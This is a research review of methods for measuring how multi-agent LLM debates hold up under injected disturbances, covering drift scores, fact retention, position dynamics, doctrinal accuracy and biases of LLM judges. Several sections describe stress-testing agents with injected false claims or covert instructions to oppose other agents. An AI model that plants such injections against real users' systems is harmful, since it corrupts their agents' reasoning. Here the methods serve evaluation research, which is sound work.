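On three sets of knowledge questions, at most 15.5% of debates drifted. Of the ones that did, between 23.3% (graduate-level science) and 45.4% (everyday moral judgments) recovered. Fewer than half of the drifting debates recovered on each of the ten tasks. A tester who disturbed a debate about a paraphrase and then saw it get worse would learn almost nothing, because nearly nine in ten such debates get worse at some point even without a disturbance.

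The high rates for writing tasks are partly due to the scoring. A translation is scored by its similarity to a reference text, so its score can fall slightly whenever an agent swaps one good word for another. In one debate, the agents argued about whether to change "statement" to "assertion" in a sentence translated from German. A multiple-choice score falls only when a right answer becomes wrong, which happens less often but matters more.

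In one such case, a woman dusted her dresser more often than her fan because one of them was easier to reach, and the agents had to fill in which one. They correctly chose the dresser in the first round. An agent playing a household manager then argued that the fan was harder to reach, which is true, but the blank called for the item that was easier to reach. By the next vote, the group had switched to the fan. A tester using FOCUS on written answers could require a minimum decline before counting a change as drift, so that synonyms are not counted.

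Eight people then read excerpts from 170 of the drifting debates and labeled what had gone wrong, often giving a debate more than one label. The most common problem was lack of progress (60 debates), followed by poor feedback (45) and lack of clarity (43), which included overanalysis and insignificant changes. Knowledge gaps and logical errors each appeared in 28. A combined category for going off topic and failing to follow instructions covered 35 debates, about a fifth. Most of the drifting debates were still about their question, so a word count like SysAR would not have detected the problem.

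*Stay Focused* also tries a measure based on meaning, which needs no answer key. A small model converts the task description and each round's messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about, and the measure tracks how similar these are. It had almost no correlation with FOCUS (0.024, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Agents can reach the right answer after discussing side issues, or a wrong one without ever leaving the question, so a tester who cares about both the topic and the quality of a debate has to measure them separately.

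A supplementary run suggests that newer models might drift more, but the result looks unreliable. On exam questions, 58.9% of debates between GPT-5-mini agents ended with a worse answer than they started with, compared with 8.7% for Llama. But none of the 355 GPT-5-mini debates kept a correct answer throughout, which is hard to believe of a much stronger model, so there may have been an error in extracting or scoring its answers.

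To use FOCUS in a perturbation test, the tester must decide whether the injected message changes y, the correct answer. If the message is false, y stays the same. If the message permanently changes the situation, the tester must update y at the injection point, or agents that take the new fact into account will appear to drift. The trolley debate has no shared answer, so the tester cannot score the group's verdict this way.

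### Following the facts

A debate can also lose the evidence it started with. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DELIBTRACE, a method for following individual facts from round to round. GPT-5 first splits the background to an issue into short factual statements that can be checked one by one. It marks a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone judges the issue. Each agent then receives some of the facts and a starting stance of yes or no. After every round, GPT-5 reads each agent's message and lists the facts it still contains.

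The retention score is based on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items two sets share by the number of items in either:

J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

For system retention, X contains every fact given to any agent, and Y contains every fact in any agent's latest message. For agent retention, the tester compares the facts each agent received with those in its own latest message, then averages the results across agents.

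System retention is a better measure of loss than the agent version, which penalizes learning. An agent that keeps all five of its facts and learns five more from the others scores 5/10, the same as an agent that learns nothing and forgets half of its own.

Diversity of opinion has its own score, the stance entropy:

H = −Σ p(θ) log p(θ)

Here p(θ) is the share of agents that take stance θ, either yes or no. Entropy is 0 when all agents agree and highest when they are evenly split.

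Wan and colleagues applied these measures to 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 issues from the news. After three rounds, the groups had lost between 22% and 72% of the critical facts. GPT-4.1 lost more than half in every arrangement of agents, while Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 lost between 22% and 38%. Stance entropy also fell, so the agents were agreeing more as they mentioned less of the evidence.

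Much of the loss seems to come from interaction between agents. Retention of critical facts fell by 19.2 percentage points when GPT-4.1 agents revised their messages on news issues three times without reading each other's, and by 67.8 points in a full discussion. The surviving facts were also vaguer than the lost ones. In 64.5% of the moral dilemmas and 58.4% of the news issues, GPT-5 judged that the remaining facts would seriously mislead a reader about what had happened.

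The design probably makes the loss larger than it would be in many debates. After the opening round, each agent received only its own previous message and the latest messages from the others, and it had to answer in a single paragraph. Once every agent left a fact out of a round, none of them could recover it. In debates where the program resends the full transcript, an agent can still pick up the fact later. Some of the apparent forgetting may also be brevity, since some models write less than others. When Wan and colleagues asked the models to describe news articles briefly, GPT-4.1 used an average of 87 words, compared with 133 for Qwen 3.5 and 146 for Gemini 3.

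In another experiment, some agents were told to keep their original view unless the evidence against it was overwhelming. Their stance entropy stayed much higher than that of other agents, but they kept hardly any more facts. A Kantian and a utilitarian told to defend opposite sides may likewise keep disagreeing to the end, even after both have dropped the details of the case.

Wan and colleagues also ran something close to a perturbation test. They gave one agent a false version of a news story and a stance opposite to that of the other agents, who kept their true facts. The false claim appeared in 58.9% of the final outputs. Of the discussions in which it appeared early, only 12.6% ended without it. The real recovery rate may be somewhat higher, because the detection prompt covers any message that "contains (or supports)" the claim, which could include messages that repeat it in order to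 reject it.

### Following positions

*A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) measures how agents' positions change relative to one another. In every round, each agent gives its position x on a statement, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and a language model gives the agent's reasoning a score q from 0 to 1. For A agents and T rounds, the four process measures are as follows.

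- Engagement is the average of q × |x(t) − x(t−1)| over all agents and all rounds after the first. It is high when agents change their positions a lot and give good reasons.
- Responsiveness is the share of changes that bring an agent closer to the average position of the others in the previous round, again weighted by q.
- Influence asymmetry shows whether one agent dominates. An agent earns credit whenever another moves closer to where it stood in the previous round. If p is the distribution of credit and H(p) its entropy, asymmetry is 1 − H(p)/log A. It is 0 when all agents have equal credit and 1 when one agent has all of it.
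- Balance is (1 − Cmax/(Ctotal + ε)) × (1 − V/(T − 2)). Ctotal is how much the spread of positions shrinks from the first round to the last, Cmax is the largest shrinkage in a single round, and V counts the times the spread changes direction. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Balance is high when agents converge gradually.

Pitre and colleagues checked the measures by telling agents to misbehave in specific ways. Refusing to change position reduced engagement by 81%, ignoring the other agents reduced responsiveness by 79%, and collapsing early into agreement reduced balance by 76%. When one agent dominated, the score for evenly shared influence fell by 83%. In each case, the measure meant to detect the problem fell further than the other three.

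They also asked people to read pairs of debates about city planning or politics and choose the better one. Choosing by the average of the four measures matched the majority of readers in 70% to 75% of pairs, depending on the topic and the models. Using a language model as judge matched the majority in 56% to 63% of pairs, and choosing the debate that reached consensus did so in 51% to 57%, barely better than chance. The comparison favors the new measures, though, because they told readers to consider engagement, responsiveness, fairness of influence and coherence, which is close to what the measures calculate. Each topic also had only 60 pairs.

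These measures suit agents that are supposed to work toward a shared view. They can go badly wrong in a debate between doctrines, as the trolley debate that returns to the lever shows. Let 2 mean that the bystander should pull the lever and −2 that the bystander should not, and give every turn a perfect reasoning score. The ten turns make five rounds:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
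| Kantian | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Utilitarian | 2 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The surgeon joins in round 2, and the utilitarian temporarily changes its verdict. Its new position matches the one the Kantian held in round 1, so the change counts entirely as the Kantian's influence. Asymmetry is 1, the score for complete domination, even though the surgeon caused the change. The Kantian's own position stays steady, which adds nothing to engagement.

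Balance works even less well here. The spread is the same in the last round as in the first, so Ctotal is 0, while Cmax is 2. As printed, the formula divides 2 by a number close to zero and gives an enormous negative result. The same happens whenever the agents agree briefly and then return fully to their original disagreement, which is what a tester hopes to see after a temporary disturbance. If neither agent had moved, balance would have been a perfect 1. For debates like this, it is safer to report the positions round by round than to reduce them to one number.

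What an agent says about its opponent's argument may also tell the tester little about its own position. Qian separates five layers of evidence, all taken from the same debates on 50 opinion questions:

- A: the label an agent gives its reply, from strongly agree to strongly disagree.
- B: how far the text of the reply agrees with the argument it answers, according to an outside model that cannot see the label.
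- C: whether the agent's chosen option or written position changes from one turn to the next.
- D: how much the probabilities behind its position change.
- E: whether its last position on the question differs from its first.

Layers A and B change easily. Agents' stated agreement changed with the tone of the instructions, and the outside model gave the same label as the agent in 82% to 92% of replies, so the change was also visible in the text. But agents switched options in only about 5% of turns, and more than nine in ten ended with the option they started with.

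In one exchange, two agents both completely disagreed that a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. One attacked two of the other's reasons, including the idea that university is a fundamental right, but still labeled its reply "strongly agree" because it shared the other's conclusion. The other accepted the criticism and rewrote its reasons, but kept its answer.

Layer D can detect this kind of partial retreat, but only in models whose next-word probabilities are readable. After an opponent pushed back, Qwen3.8-27B still gave its chosen option a probability above 90% on average. But when Qian asked it to rate its own earlier statement, its most likely answer was "completely agree" after neutral filler and only "mostly agree" after pushback in 46 of 55 cases. Inkling, the other model with readable probabilities, hardly changed its rating.

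When an agent strongly agreed with an argument against its position, it usually switched options. It always switched when the committee's models came from the same developer, and did so in 55% of cases when they came from different developers. Such strong agreement was rare, with 16 to 20 cases in each type of committee, and the agents chose their own labels, so the agreement may not have caused the switch.

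Qian also disturbed some recorded debates partway through by privately instructing one agent to oppose the message it was answering. The other agent then replied without knowing about the instruction. In the undisturbed versions of these debates, 25.7% of the replies at this point leaned toward disagreement, compared with 76.0% after the forced opposition. Yet the share of agents that changed their option rose only from 6.4% to 7.7%. A tester would therefore find a large disturbance by looking at the labels but almost none by looking at the options.

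### When two measures disagree

The same recovery can score differently on FOCUS and fact retention. Suppose two agents are discussing whether to evacuate a hospital during a blackout. Both start with four facts: the generator has fuel for ten hours, repairs will take six, the access road is flooded, and twelve patients cannot safely be moved. The correct answer is to stay. Just before round 2, the program injects a false report that the fuel will last only four hours. In round 3, the agents notice that the report contradicts their original briefing.

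| Round | Recommendation | Answer score | Facts the agents mention | System retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stay | 1 | Fuel, repairs, road, patients | 1.00 |
| 2 | Evacuate | 0 | Repairs | 0.25 |
| 3 | Stay | 1 | Fuel, repairs | 0.50 |

The FOCUS values, −1 and +1, add up to 0, which counts as full recovery, but retention is only half of what it was. The agents have returned to the right answer but no longer mention the flooded road or the patients who can't be moved. They will need those two facts most if they next learn that repairs will take twelve hours.

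The choice of measure should therefore depend on what the perturbation could damage.

| Perturbation | Suitable measure | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary change of question | Number of turns until the debate returns, plus the share of later turns that are relevant to either question | Have a person check a sample of turns, including some from before the injection |
| A false claim, where the question has a known answer | FOCUS | Collect an answer after every round |
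| A permanent change that alters the correct answer | FOCUS | Change the answer key at the injection point |
| Lost or damaged messages | System retention of critical facts | Record whether the missing facts were still in the transcript |
| A hostile or friendly tone | Stated agreement and chosen option | Report the two separately |
| An agent that tries to dominate | Influence asymmetry | Make sure that no new fact arrives in the same round |

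## Measuring doctrinal accuracy

A record of positions can show that an agent never changed its verdict, but not whether it kept its reasons. Suppose the Kantian agent tells the bystander to leave the lever alone in every round, but after the surgeon appears it does so because six patients need her. It has stopped reasoning like a Kantian without changing its answer. Doctrinal accuracy therefore has to come from what each turn argues, and a turn can match its doctrine in four ways:

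- Vocabulary: the turn uses the doctrine's characteristic words, such as "duty".
- Stated principle: the agent puts forward a principle that belongs to the doctrine.
- Application: the principle and the facts of the case together support the agent's conclusion.
- Consistency: the turn fits the agent's earlier turns, or the agent explains the change.

How an agent applies its doctrine matters most, and its vocabulary is only a rough sign of that. An agent can be consistent without being accurate if it misunderstood its doctrine from the beginning. The tester should compare the agent's principles rather than its verdicts. Otherwise, a utilitarian agent that recalculates when the surgeon appears will look inconsistent.

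### Two keywords per turn

HDE measures vocabulary. Masłowski and Chudziak list keywords for each framework, including "categorical imperative" and "duty" for Kant, and a turn passes if it contains at least two of them. (Their crisis study instead scores how closely agents adhere to their axioms.) The table applies the keyword test to three invented turns by the Kantian agent, using only those two keywords.

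| Invented turn | HDE's score | Kantian principle? | Correct application? | Consistent with its brief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Lives can't be added up, so five of them do not outweigh one. The bystander should leave the lever alone." | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. "The categorical imperative gives us a duty to humanity, and humanity is best served when fewer people die. The bystander should pull the lever." | 1 | In name only | No | No |
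| 3. "My opponent claims that the categorical imperative, properly understood, is a duty to save as many people as possible." | 1 | No, only a report | None attempted | Nothing to compare |

HDE's measure gives this agent an accuracy of 0.67, although the agent applied its doctrine in only one of three turns, and that turn failed. The third turn is hard for any measure to score, because the agent didn't apply its doctrine but did nothing wrong. It's best to count such turns separately, so that an agent doesn't lose points for summarizing its opponent.

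A second HDE measure, cross-referencing, is the share of turns in which an agent refers to its opponents' frameworks. It is meant to distinguish a real exchange from parallel monologues. It doesn't measure whether the references are fair, so a turn that misrepresents Mill as caring only about his own pleasure would still count.

Human readers can miss a misused doctrine as easily as a keyword count can. HDE's single-agent tutor, which drew on the writings of seven philosophers, gave a Kantian defense of pulling the lever, and none of its five students caught the mistake. The students in the experiment rated their own knowledge of philosophy as low to moderate. The tutor's group also had the highest score for changing their stance on the dilemma, 0.8 compared with 0 to 0.4 in the other groups, so a misused doctrine may still persuade readers who cannot spot it.

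### How identity-grounded retrieval works

HDE's main protection against such errors is the identity graph it adapted from Platnick and colleagues. Their procedure has eight steps, shown here for the Kantian agent when the surgeon appears:

1. The agent's program receives the moderator's announcement.
2. It selects the memories most relevant to the announcement.
3. It combines them with the announcement to form the working memory.
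4. A language model reads the working memory and writes a search strategy. This names the kinds of relation to look for, such as "values" or "believes", gives each a high or medium priority, and adds some keywords.
5. The program searches the identity graph, whose entries are triplets such as (Kant, rejects, adding up lives). It takes all the high-priority matches first, then medium-priority ones until it has enough. It tries the keywords only if nothing has matched.
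6. It rewrites the triplets as sentences and adds them to the working memory.
7. The model writes the turn from the combined text.
8. The program may update the graph with new beliefs or experiences.

Platnick and colleagues left the last step out of their experiments, and a perturbation test should leave it out too. Otherwise the Kantian's graph could end up containing the belief that surgeons' lives count for more, and later turns would follow an altered doctrine.

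HDE's filter, which removes retrieved material that violates a philosopher's prohibitions, works between steps 5 and 6. If N is the set of prohibitions, K the retrieved material and WM the working memory, the filter produces

WM′ = WM ⊕ (K \ {f ∈ K : f violates some n in N})

For example, an entry that recommends counting lives would never reach the Kantian agent's prompt. Masłowski and Chudziak do not explain how the program recognizes a violation.

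The filter also acts before the model writes anything, so a model given only sound Kantian beliefs can still produce the second invented turn, which reduces duty to humanity to counting people. Platnick and colleagues suggest checking the finished action and blocking it if it contradicts the agent's identity, but they leave this for future work.

The paper's own evidence for the method comes from a simulated election for mayor. At each step, the candidates took a 20-question quiz about who they were, and the program scored each answer by its similarity in meaning to the correct one. When the two candidates ran on GPT-4o mini, retrieval had raised their scores by the last step from 0.51 to 0.58 and from 0.52 to 0.60. The gain is modest, especially since the candidates with retrieval could consult their graphs during the quiz.

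GPT-4.1 also rated, from 1 to 10, how well each action fit the candidate's identity. Candidates running on a small Qwen model scored around 9 in every condition, even though they were often stuck in repetitive loops. An agent can stay in character by repeating itself, so doctrinal accuracy should be reported with a coherence score.

### The ablation

Masłowski and Chudziak ran their eight debates with Kant and Aquinas as an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. They compared four versions of HDE, all able to search the philosophers' texts. One added identity-grounded retrieval, one added opponent modeling (the fixed profiles of opponents' weaknesses), the full system added both, and one added neither. They tested each version on two of the injected questions, the one about pushing and the one about the scientist.

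| Version | Doctrinal accuracy | Cross-referencing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Plain retrieval and identity-grounded retrieval | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Plain retrieval and opponent modeling | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Full system | 1.00 | 0.45 |

Identity-grounded retrieval raised accuracy by 39 percentage points, and opponent modeling raised cross-referencing by 35. Opponent modeling also raised accuracy by 28 points, which Masłowski and Chudziak had not expected. They suggest that agents have to spell out their own position to attack someone else's.

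Both accuracy scores could have risen without any change in the agents' reasoning. An identity graph puts the doctrine's vocabulary into the prompt before every turn, and the measure then counts that vocabulary. An agent that attacks a rival school will also tend to name its own for contrast. A fifth version could test this explanation by giving each agent a list of its doctrine's keywords but no beliefs. If that version also scored about 0.90, the graph would have contributed little beyond vocabulary.

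The scores of individual agents are based on very few turns, because ten turns split among four philosophers give each of them two or three. With plain retrieval, Aquinas scored 0.00 in some debates because he offered generic moral argument instead of natural law. Mill scored 0.33 on the question about pushing, which means that one of his three turns passed, and one more keyword in another turn could have doubled his score.

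Mill's score also suggests that the measure covers the whole debate. If the four philosophers speak in rotation, nobody gets three turns after the injection, so at least one of the turns behind Mill's score must have come before it. The lowest cross-referencing score supports this too, since 0.05 is one turn in twenty, and two complete debates have twenty turns. An average over turns before and after the injection can show which version of HDE uses more doctrinal language, but not how the injected question affected that language.

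### Writing the doctrine down

A better measure starts with a written list of what the doctrine commits an agent to and what it forbids. *MoReBench* (2025) shows how to make one. Fifty-three specialists in moral philosophy wrote its 23,018 criteria for judging reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas, and a second specialist reviewed each list. Every criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). A response scores 100 if it meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones, and 0 if it meets all the negative criteria and none of the positive ones.

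A short checklist for the Kantian agent, scored in the same spirit, gives these results for the three invented turns:

| Criterion | Weight | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to settle the case by adding up lives | +3 | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Concludes that the bystander should leave the lever alone | +2 | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Justifies its own verdict by the number of lives saved | −3 | Not met | Met | Not met |
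| Score | | 100 | 0 | 38 |

The first two scores are now in the right order. The third turn scores 38 because it avoids the forbidden argument, which is worth 3 of the 8 points, but an off-topic remark would also score 38. It is therefore safer to report commitments and prohibitions separately. The tester can check each turn for violated prohibitions and check commitments across all of an agent's turns, since no single turn should have to cover every commitment.

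A companion set, MoReBench-Theory, tests reasoning under an assigned doctrine, with 30 dilemmas for each of five doctrines. The models averaged 65.9% on Kantian ethics and 64.8% on act utilitarianism, but only 58.0% on Aristotelian virtue ethics and 56.7% on a contract theory based on self-interest. On virtue ethics, the best model scored 74.7% and the worst 27.9%. The scores come from 2025 models and measure their private reasoning, not their final answers. Even so, the gaps suggest that a philosopher in a design like HDE's could score lower than an opponent simply because the model handles that philosopher's doctrine less well.

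Expert checklists can also be flawed. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, found that 44% of the human-written criteria in *MoReBench* broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting them to follow the rule raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. A perturbation could easily have a smaller effect, so the tester must finalize the checklist's wording before the debates and use the same checklist to score the turns before and after the injection.

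Zhu and Lazar also asked models to write checklists for 100 of the dilemmas. Lists by three leading models contained 84% to 89% of the human experts' points, while the same models' ordinary answers covered only 68% to 72%. An agent that omits a point in a debate turn may therefore have chosen to argue something else. Testers could save money by having a model draft the checklist and paying specialists to correct it. Grading is cheaper. In *MoReBench*, the judge model chosen for the main experiments cost $1.91 in a trial on 7,176 pairs of responses and criteria. Testers also need extra criteria for each perturbation, because putting a surgeon on the side track, for example, changes what counts as a correct application.

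Given a checklist, a program can run an entailment check, which tests whether each turn implies each item, contradicts it or does neither. Ten turns and 20 items require 200 comparisons. The same method can compare an agent's turns with one another, but comparing them in pairs can miss contradictions that involve three or more turns. Suppose the Kantian agent says at turn 1 that killing an innocent person is always wrong, at turn 5 that diverting a trolley toward someone is killing, and at turn 7 that the bystander should pull the lever and send the trolley toward an innocent person. These statements are inconsistent only when all three are taken together.

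### Questioning the agents

The agents can also answer questions about their doctrine outside the debate. Kim, Im and colleagues (2026), in *PICON*, base their method on a declassified CIA report from 1954 about how the Hungarian secret police exposed false identities. A questioning model first asks an agent ten basic questions about its life. It then asks 40 more, each following from earlier answers, and checks factual claims by searching the web. At the end, it repeats the first ten. The method gives three scores:

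- Internal consistency = 2CN / (C + N). C is the share of turns with a substantive answer, and N is the share of later answers that contradict nothing the agent has already said.
- External consistency uses the same formula. C is now the share of turns that contain something to look up on the web, and N is the average share of claims that the web evidence does not refute.
- Retest consistency is the share of repeated questions that get the same answer again.

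The first two are calculated as harmonic means, which penalizes evasion. An agent that answers two questions out of ten and never contradicts itself has an ordinary average of 0.6 but a harmonic mean of 0.33. Kim and colleagues tested eight groups of agents, including one that earlier research had reported as highly consistent. That group avoided contradiction in 96% of its answers, but only 20% of its answers were substantive, so its internal consistency was 0.31, compared with 0.90 for 63 human volunteers. A Kantian agent that keeps remarking how difficult the dilemma is would also score low.

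PICON needs some changes before it can measure doctrinal accuracy. Kim and colleagues deliberately left out values and personality, because real people often hold values that seem to conflict. Such conflicts are harder to excuse in an agent defending a doctrine. To test external consistency, the tester would compare a Kantian agent's claims with Kant's works instead of the web. To test retest consistency, the tester would ask the same question about principle before and after the injection, such as whether it is ever right to sacrifice one person for the benefit of others.

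The questions should not become part of the debate, because they would remind the agent of its doctrine. Since the model keeps no memory between requests, the tester can copy the transcript at any point, put the questions to the copy, and then continue the original debate without them. It is better to question several copies, because an answer can change even without a disturbance. When Kim and colleagues asked the same basic questions in a fresh session, average consistency ranged from 0.31 to 0.92 depending on the group. The main drawback is the number of requests, since a full PICON interview takes 50 turns for each agent before the repeated questions.

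### Blind identification

Specialists can also judge whether a text sounds like the right philosopher. In an early experiment, philosophers trained GPT-3 further on the works of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher of mind. They asked Dennett ten questions and collected four answers to each from the model. Experts on Dennett's work then tried to pick out his answer from the five. They succeeded about half the time, compared with 20% for guessing. On two of the questions, they chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while ordinary participants were close to chance.

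GPT-3 is long out of date, but the gap between readers is still instructive. If ordinary readers can barely tell a philosopher from an imitation, their approval is weak evidence of doctrinal accuracy. A model can also seem wise without being faithful to anyone's doctrine. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2025 study in which a model rivaled an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise.

In a perturbation test, Kant scholars could read turns from before and after the injection, without names or turn numbers, and decide which doctrine each one follows. The tester should first have the turns rewritten in plain language, because the scholars might otherwise assign the second invented turn to Kant just because it mentions the categorical imperative. Rewriting can damage a subtle argument, and specialists are expensive, so this method suits a small sample used to check a cheaper measure. Nobody can ask Kant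 what he would have said about the surgeon, a limit the Dennett experiment did not have.

### Accuracy before the injection

An accuracy of 0.5 after the surgeon appears could mean that the disturbance made the agent lose half its doctrine, or that the agent never applied its doctrine more than half the time. Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, ran into this problem without injecting a disturbance. They had language models draft a constitution for a community of AI agents in 40 sessions. In each session, a single model played all the characters, including an idealist, a pragmatist and a libertarian. Half the sessions also had a hostile character, the Hegemon, who was supposed to oppose the others.

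In two of the six model families, Mistral and Elephant Alpha, the Hegemon voted for every proposal. All the characters had submitted proposals before the debate, and in these two families the Hegemon's were already indistinguishable from the cooperative ones. Ricaud and Galushko write, "The persona fails from the start, not under social pressure." Someone who saw only the votes would probably conclude that the group had pressured the Hegemon into agreeing. In another family, Z-AI, the Hegemon voted against 94% of the provisions, which shows that a model could play the role.

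Screening can catch such agents early. In an older experiment, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024, *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*) assigned nationalities to GPT-3.5 agents and asked each one privately for its opinion on an international issue. They excluded agents whose answers did not fit survey results from the assigned country. The remaining agents discussed the issue in groups of five and then answered privately again.

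Even the first turn of a debate can be too late to measure a baseline. In the discussions Baltaji and colleagues studied, the agent that spoke first often departed from its private opinion before any other agent had spoken. They attribute this to the list of participants in the prompt, which was enough to make the agent anticipate the others' views. A tester should therefore question the Kantian agent once before its prompt lists the other participants, and again just before the injection.

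HDE's main debate provides little text for the second measurement, because only three turns come before the injected question and at least one of the four philosophers has not spoken by then. However, the philosophers confer with their teammates and answer the moderator's questions before the debate begins, and those messages could serve as a baseline without adding turns to the debate.

### Concessions and disputes within a doctrine

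A faithful agent can still concede a point. The Kantian may accept that six patients will die without the surgeon, because its doctrine doesn't deny that fact. It may also admit that it applied a principle badly and correct itself. It leaves its doctrine only when it gives up the principle. If a strong argument led it to do so, the tester may want to record that separately from an unexplained change, though an agent told to defend Kant to the end has failed its task either way.

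Private answers also help distinguish conformity from a change of mind. Baltaji and colleagues call it conformity when an agent voices a view in the discussion that it held neither before nor afterwards. If the new view survives in private, the agent may have changed its mind. But a changed answer need not come from the discussion. After debates, 15.6% of the private opinions matched neither the agent's first answer nor anything anyone had said. Agents also introduced themselves with the wrong nationality in 3.1% of debate messages, despite instructions to stand firm, compared with 0.3% in discussions where they were told to collaborate.

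Another option is to make the agents keep records. In *CHAL*, the system described in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), every agent has a structured set of beliefs that it refines through challenges and rebuttals. A tester could look up which challenge came before a change in belief and judge whether it justified the change. The number of challenges and rebuttals grows quickly with the number of agents. If every agent challenges every other one once per round, two agents produce two such exchanges, and four produce twelve.

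Specialists sometimes disagree about what a doctrine requires. Kant's ethics forbids treating a person merely as a means. Pushing someone in front of the trolley uses that person's body to stop it. Diverting the trolley toward someone on a side track arguably does not use that person, because the five people on the main track would be just as safe if the side track were empty. A Kantian can therefore forbid the push and permit the lever. Masłowski and Chudziak hold that defending lever-pulling fundamentally contradicts Kant's views, but on this reading their tutor may have been right, depending on the argument it gave. HDE's question about pushing and pulling raises the same dispute, so an agent that answers it well could fail a checklist based on the stricter reading.

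Assigning a narrower doctrine partly solves the problem. MoReBench-Theory, for example, specifies Bentham's act utilitarianism and gives its experts a detailed definition. HDE puts Mill and Bentham on the same team, though Mill thought some pleasures were better in kind than others and Bentham did not. An agent representing Mill would be inaccurate if it followed Bentham on that point, even though both philosophers are utilitarians.

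The tester can also score the reasoning without scoring the verdict. *MoReBench* checked whether its checklists favored one side by having experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference well within chance. Scoring only the Kantian agent's reasoning would mean dropping the criterion about leaving the lever alone, unless the brief requires that verdict, and keeping the two about adding up lives. The second invented turn would still score 0, because it justifies pulling the lever by the number of people saved. A turn that permitted pulling the lever because nobody is being used would pass if it also refused to add up lives.

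## Using a language model as the judge

Applying a checklist by hand is slow. The experts who annotated the crisis debates of Masłowski and Chudziak managed about five turns an hour, so annotating one turn from each of the 270 debates would take about 54 hours. A language model can score all of them quickly, but the tester then has to work out how much of a difference between two scores comes from the debates and how much from the judge.

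### What the judge reads

For each turn, a program sends the judge a request containing the turn, some background, a list of criteria and a scale. The judge returns its scores in a fixed format. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (Bilgin, Sami and Licato, 2026) uses eight criteria, each worth 0 to 5 points: factual grounding, logical structure, evidence quality, clarity of reasoning, premise relevance, premise sufficiency, handling of counterarguments, and specificity. Its judge was meant to help pick the winning answer, so no criterion measures whether an agent follows an assigned doctrine. An agent assigned Kantian ethics could score close to the full 40 points with a well-made argument based on the number of lives saved.

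A total can also hide a serious failure. A turn that scores 5 on seven criteria and 0 on logical structure still gets 35. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) had their judge score instruction following, justification quality and evidence grounding. They also added a separate flag for critical failures, which applies however high the other scores are.

Scores for different criteria may also reflect one general impression, which researchers on human grading call a halo effect. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) roughly halved this effect in experiments on student essays by asking for each criterion in a separate request. Separate requests cost more, but a tester who wants to know whether an agent stayed coherent while losing its doctrine needs a coherence score that can stay high when the doctrine score falls.

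The background given to the judge matters as much as the criteria. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, varied only what the judge saw on seven benchmarks. Changing this made more difference than choosing among three judges whose prices differed 10- to 17-fold. When a system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that had not seen the constraints, its answers on instruction following and question answering ended up worse than the originals. A judge of the trolley debate therefore needs the Kantian agent's brief. Without it, the judge may apply a different reading of Kant, perhaps one that permits pulling the lever.

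| Material | Show or hide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The turn and the transcript before it | Show | Relevance and consistency depend on the earlier turns |
| The current facts, including the injected text | Show | A turn about the surgeon looks irrelevant without her |
| The agent's brief | Show | The judge should apply the assigned doctrine, not its own version |
| Later turns | Hide | A later collapse could lower the score of a sound turn |
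| The condition, and whether the run is clean or disturbed | Hide | The judge may score what it expects to find |
| The model that wrote the turn | Hide | Labels of authorship change scores |
| Scores for other turns | Hide | Earlier scores influence new ones |

The tester can't hide the disturbance itself, but the program can present it as an ordinary moderator message, without a label such as "shock".

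The evidence for hiding authorship from the judge comes from Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. They asked ten models to rate selections of story ideas on a seven-point scale. On average, the models scored the same selection 0.29 to 0.57 points higher, depending on the criterion, when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's. Who had actually produced the selection made no difference.

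Earlier scores have a similar effect. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, they presented the text as a revision and added a random low score from an earlier attempt. Seven of the models gave lower scores, by 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A warning to disregard the added information did not reduce the effect in the case they tested. A judge that can see its score for turn 4 while scoring turn 5 might understate both the damage from a perturbation and the recovery.

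### Private plans and public speech

Masłowski and Chudziak call their crisis system Knowledge-Grounded Counterfactual Reasoning (KG-CFR). In it, three agents debate a blackout, a biocontainment crisis and an orbital strike. One agent defends the survival of core nodes, another defends a veto on sacrifice, and the third defends the order of the system. All three run on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so differences between conditions cannot come from using different models.

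The program injects four kinds of shock on a schedule. Information goes missing at turns 3 and 4, and failures start to compound at turns 5 and 6. The other shocks are forced trade-offs and personal attacks. Masłowski and Chudziak expected no difference between the systems under personal attacks, and checked this with an equivalence test. Every debate received shocks, so there are no undisturbed debates to compare them with.

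In the full system, an agent prepares each turn in four steps:

1. A private planner combines the claims of both opponents and writes the worst counter-argument the agent might face.
2. The program removes common words from this counter-argument and uses the five longest remaining words to search the agent's doctrine.
3. The planner chooses which opposing claim to target and what kind of weakness to attack, such as an inconsistency. It also decides whether to counter, change direction or concede.
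4. The program puts the strategy at the very end of the prompt for the speaker, which writes the public message, and marks it as urgent.

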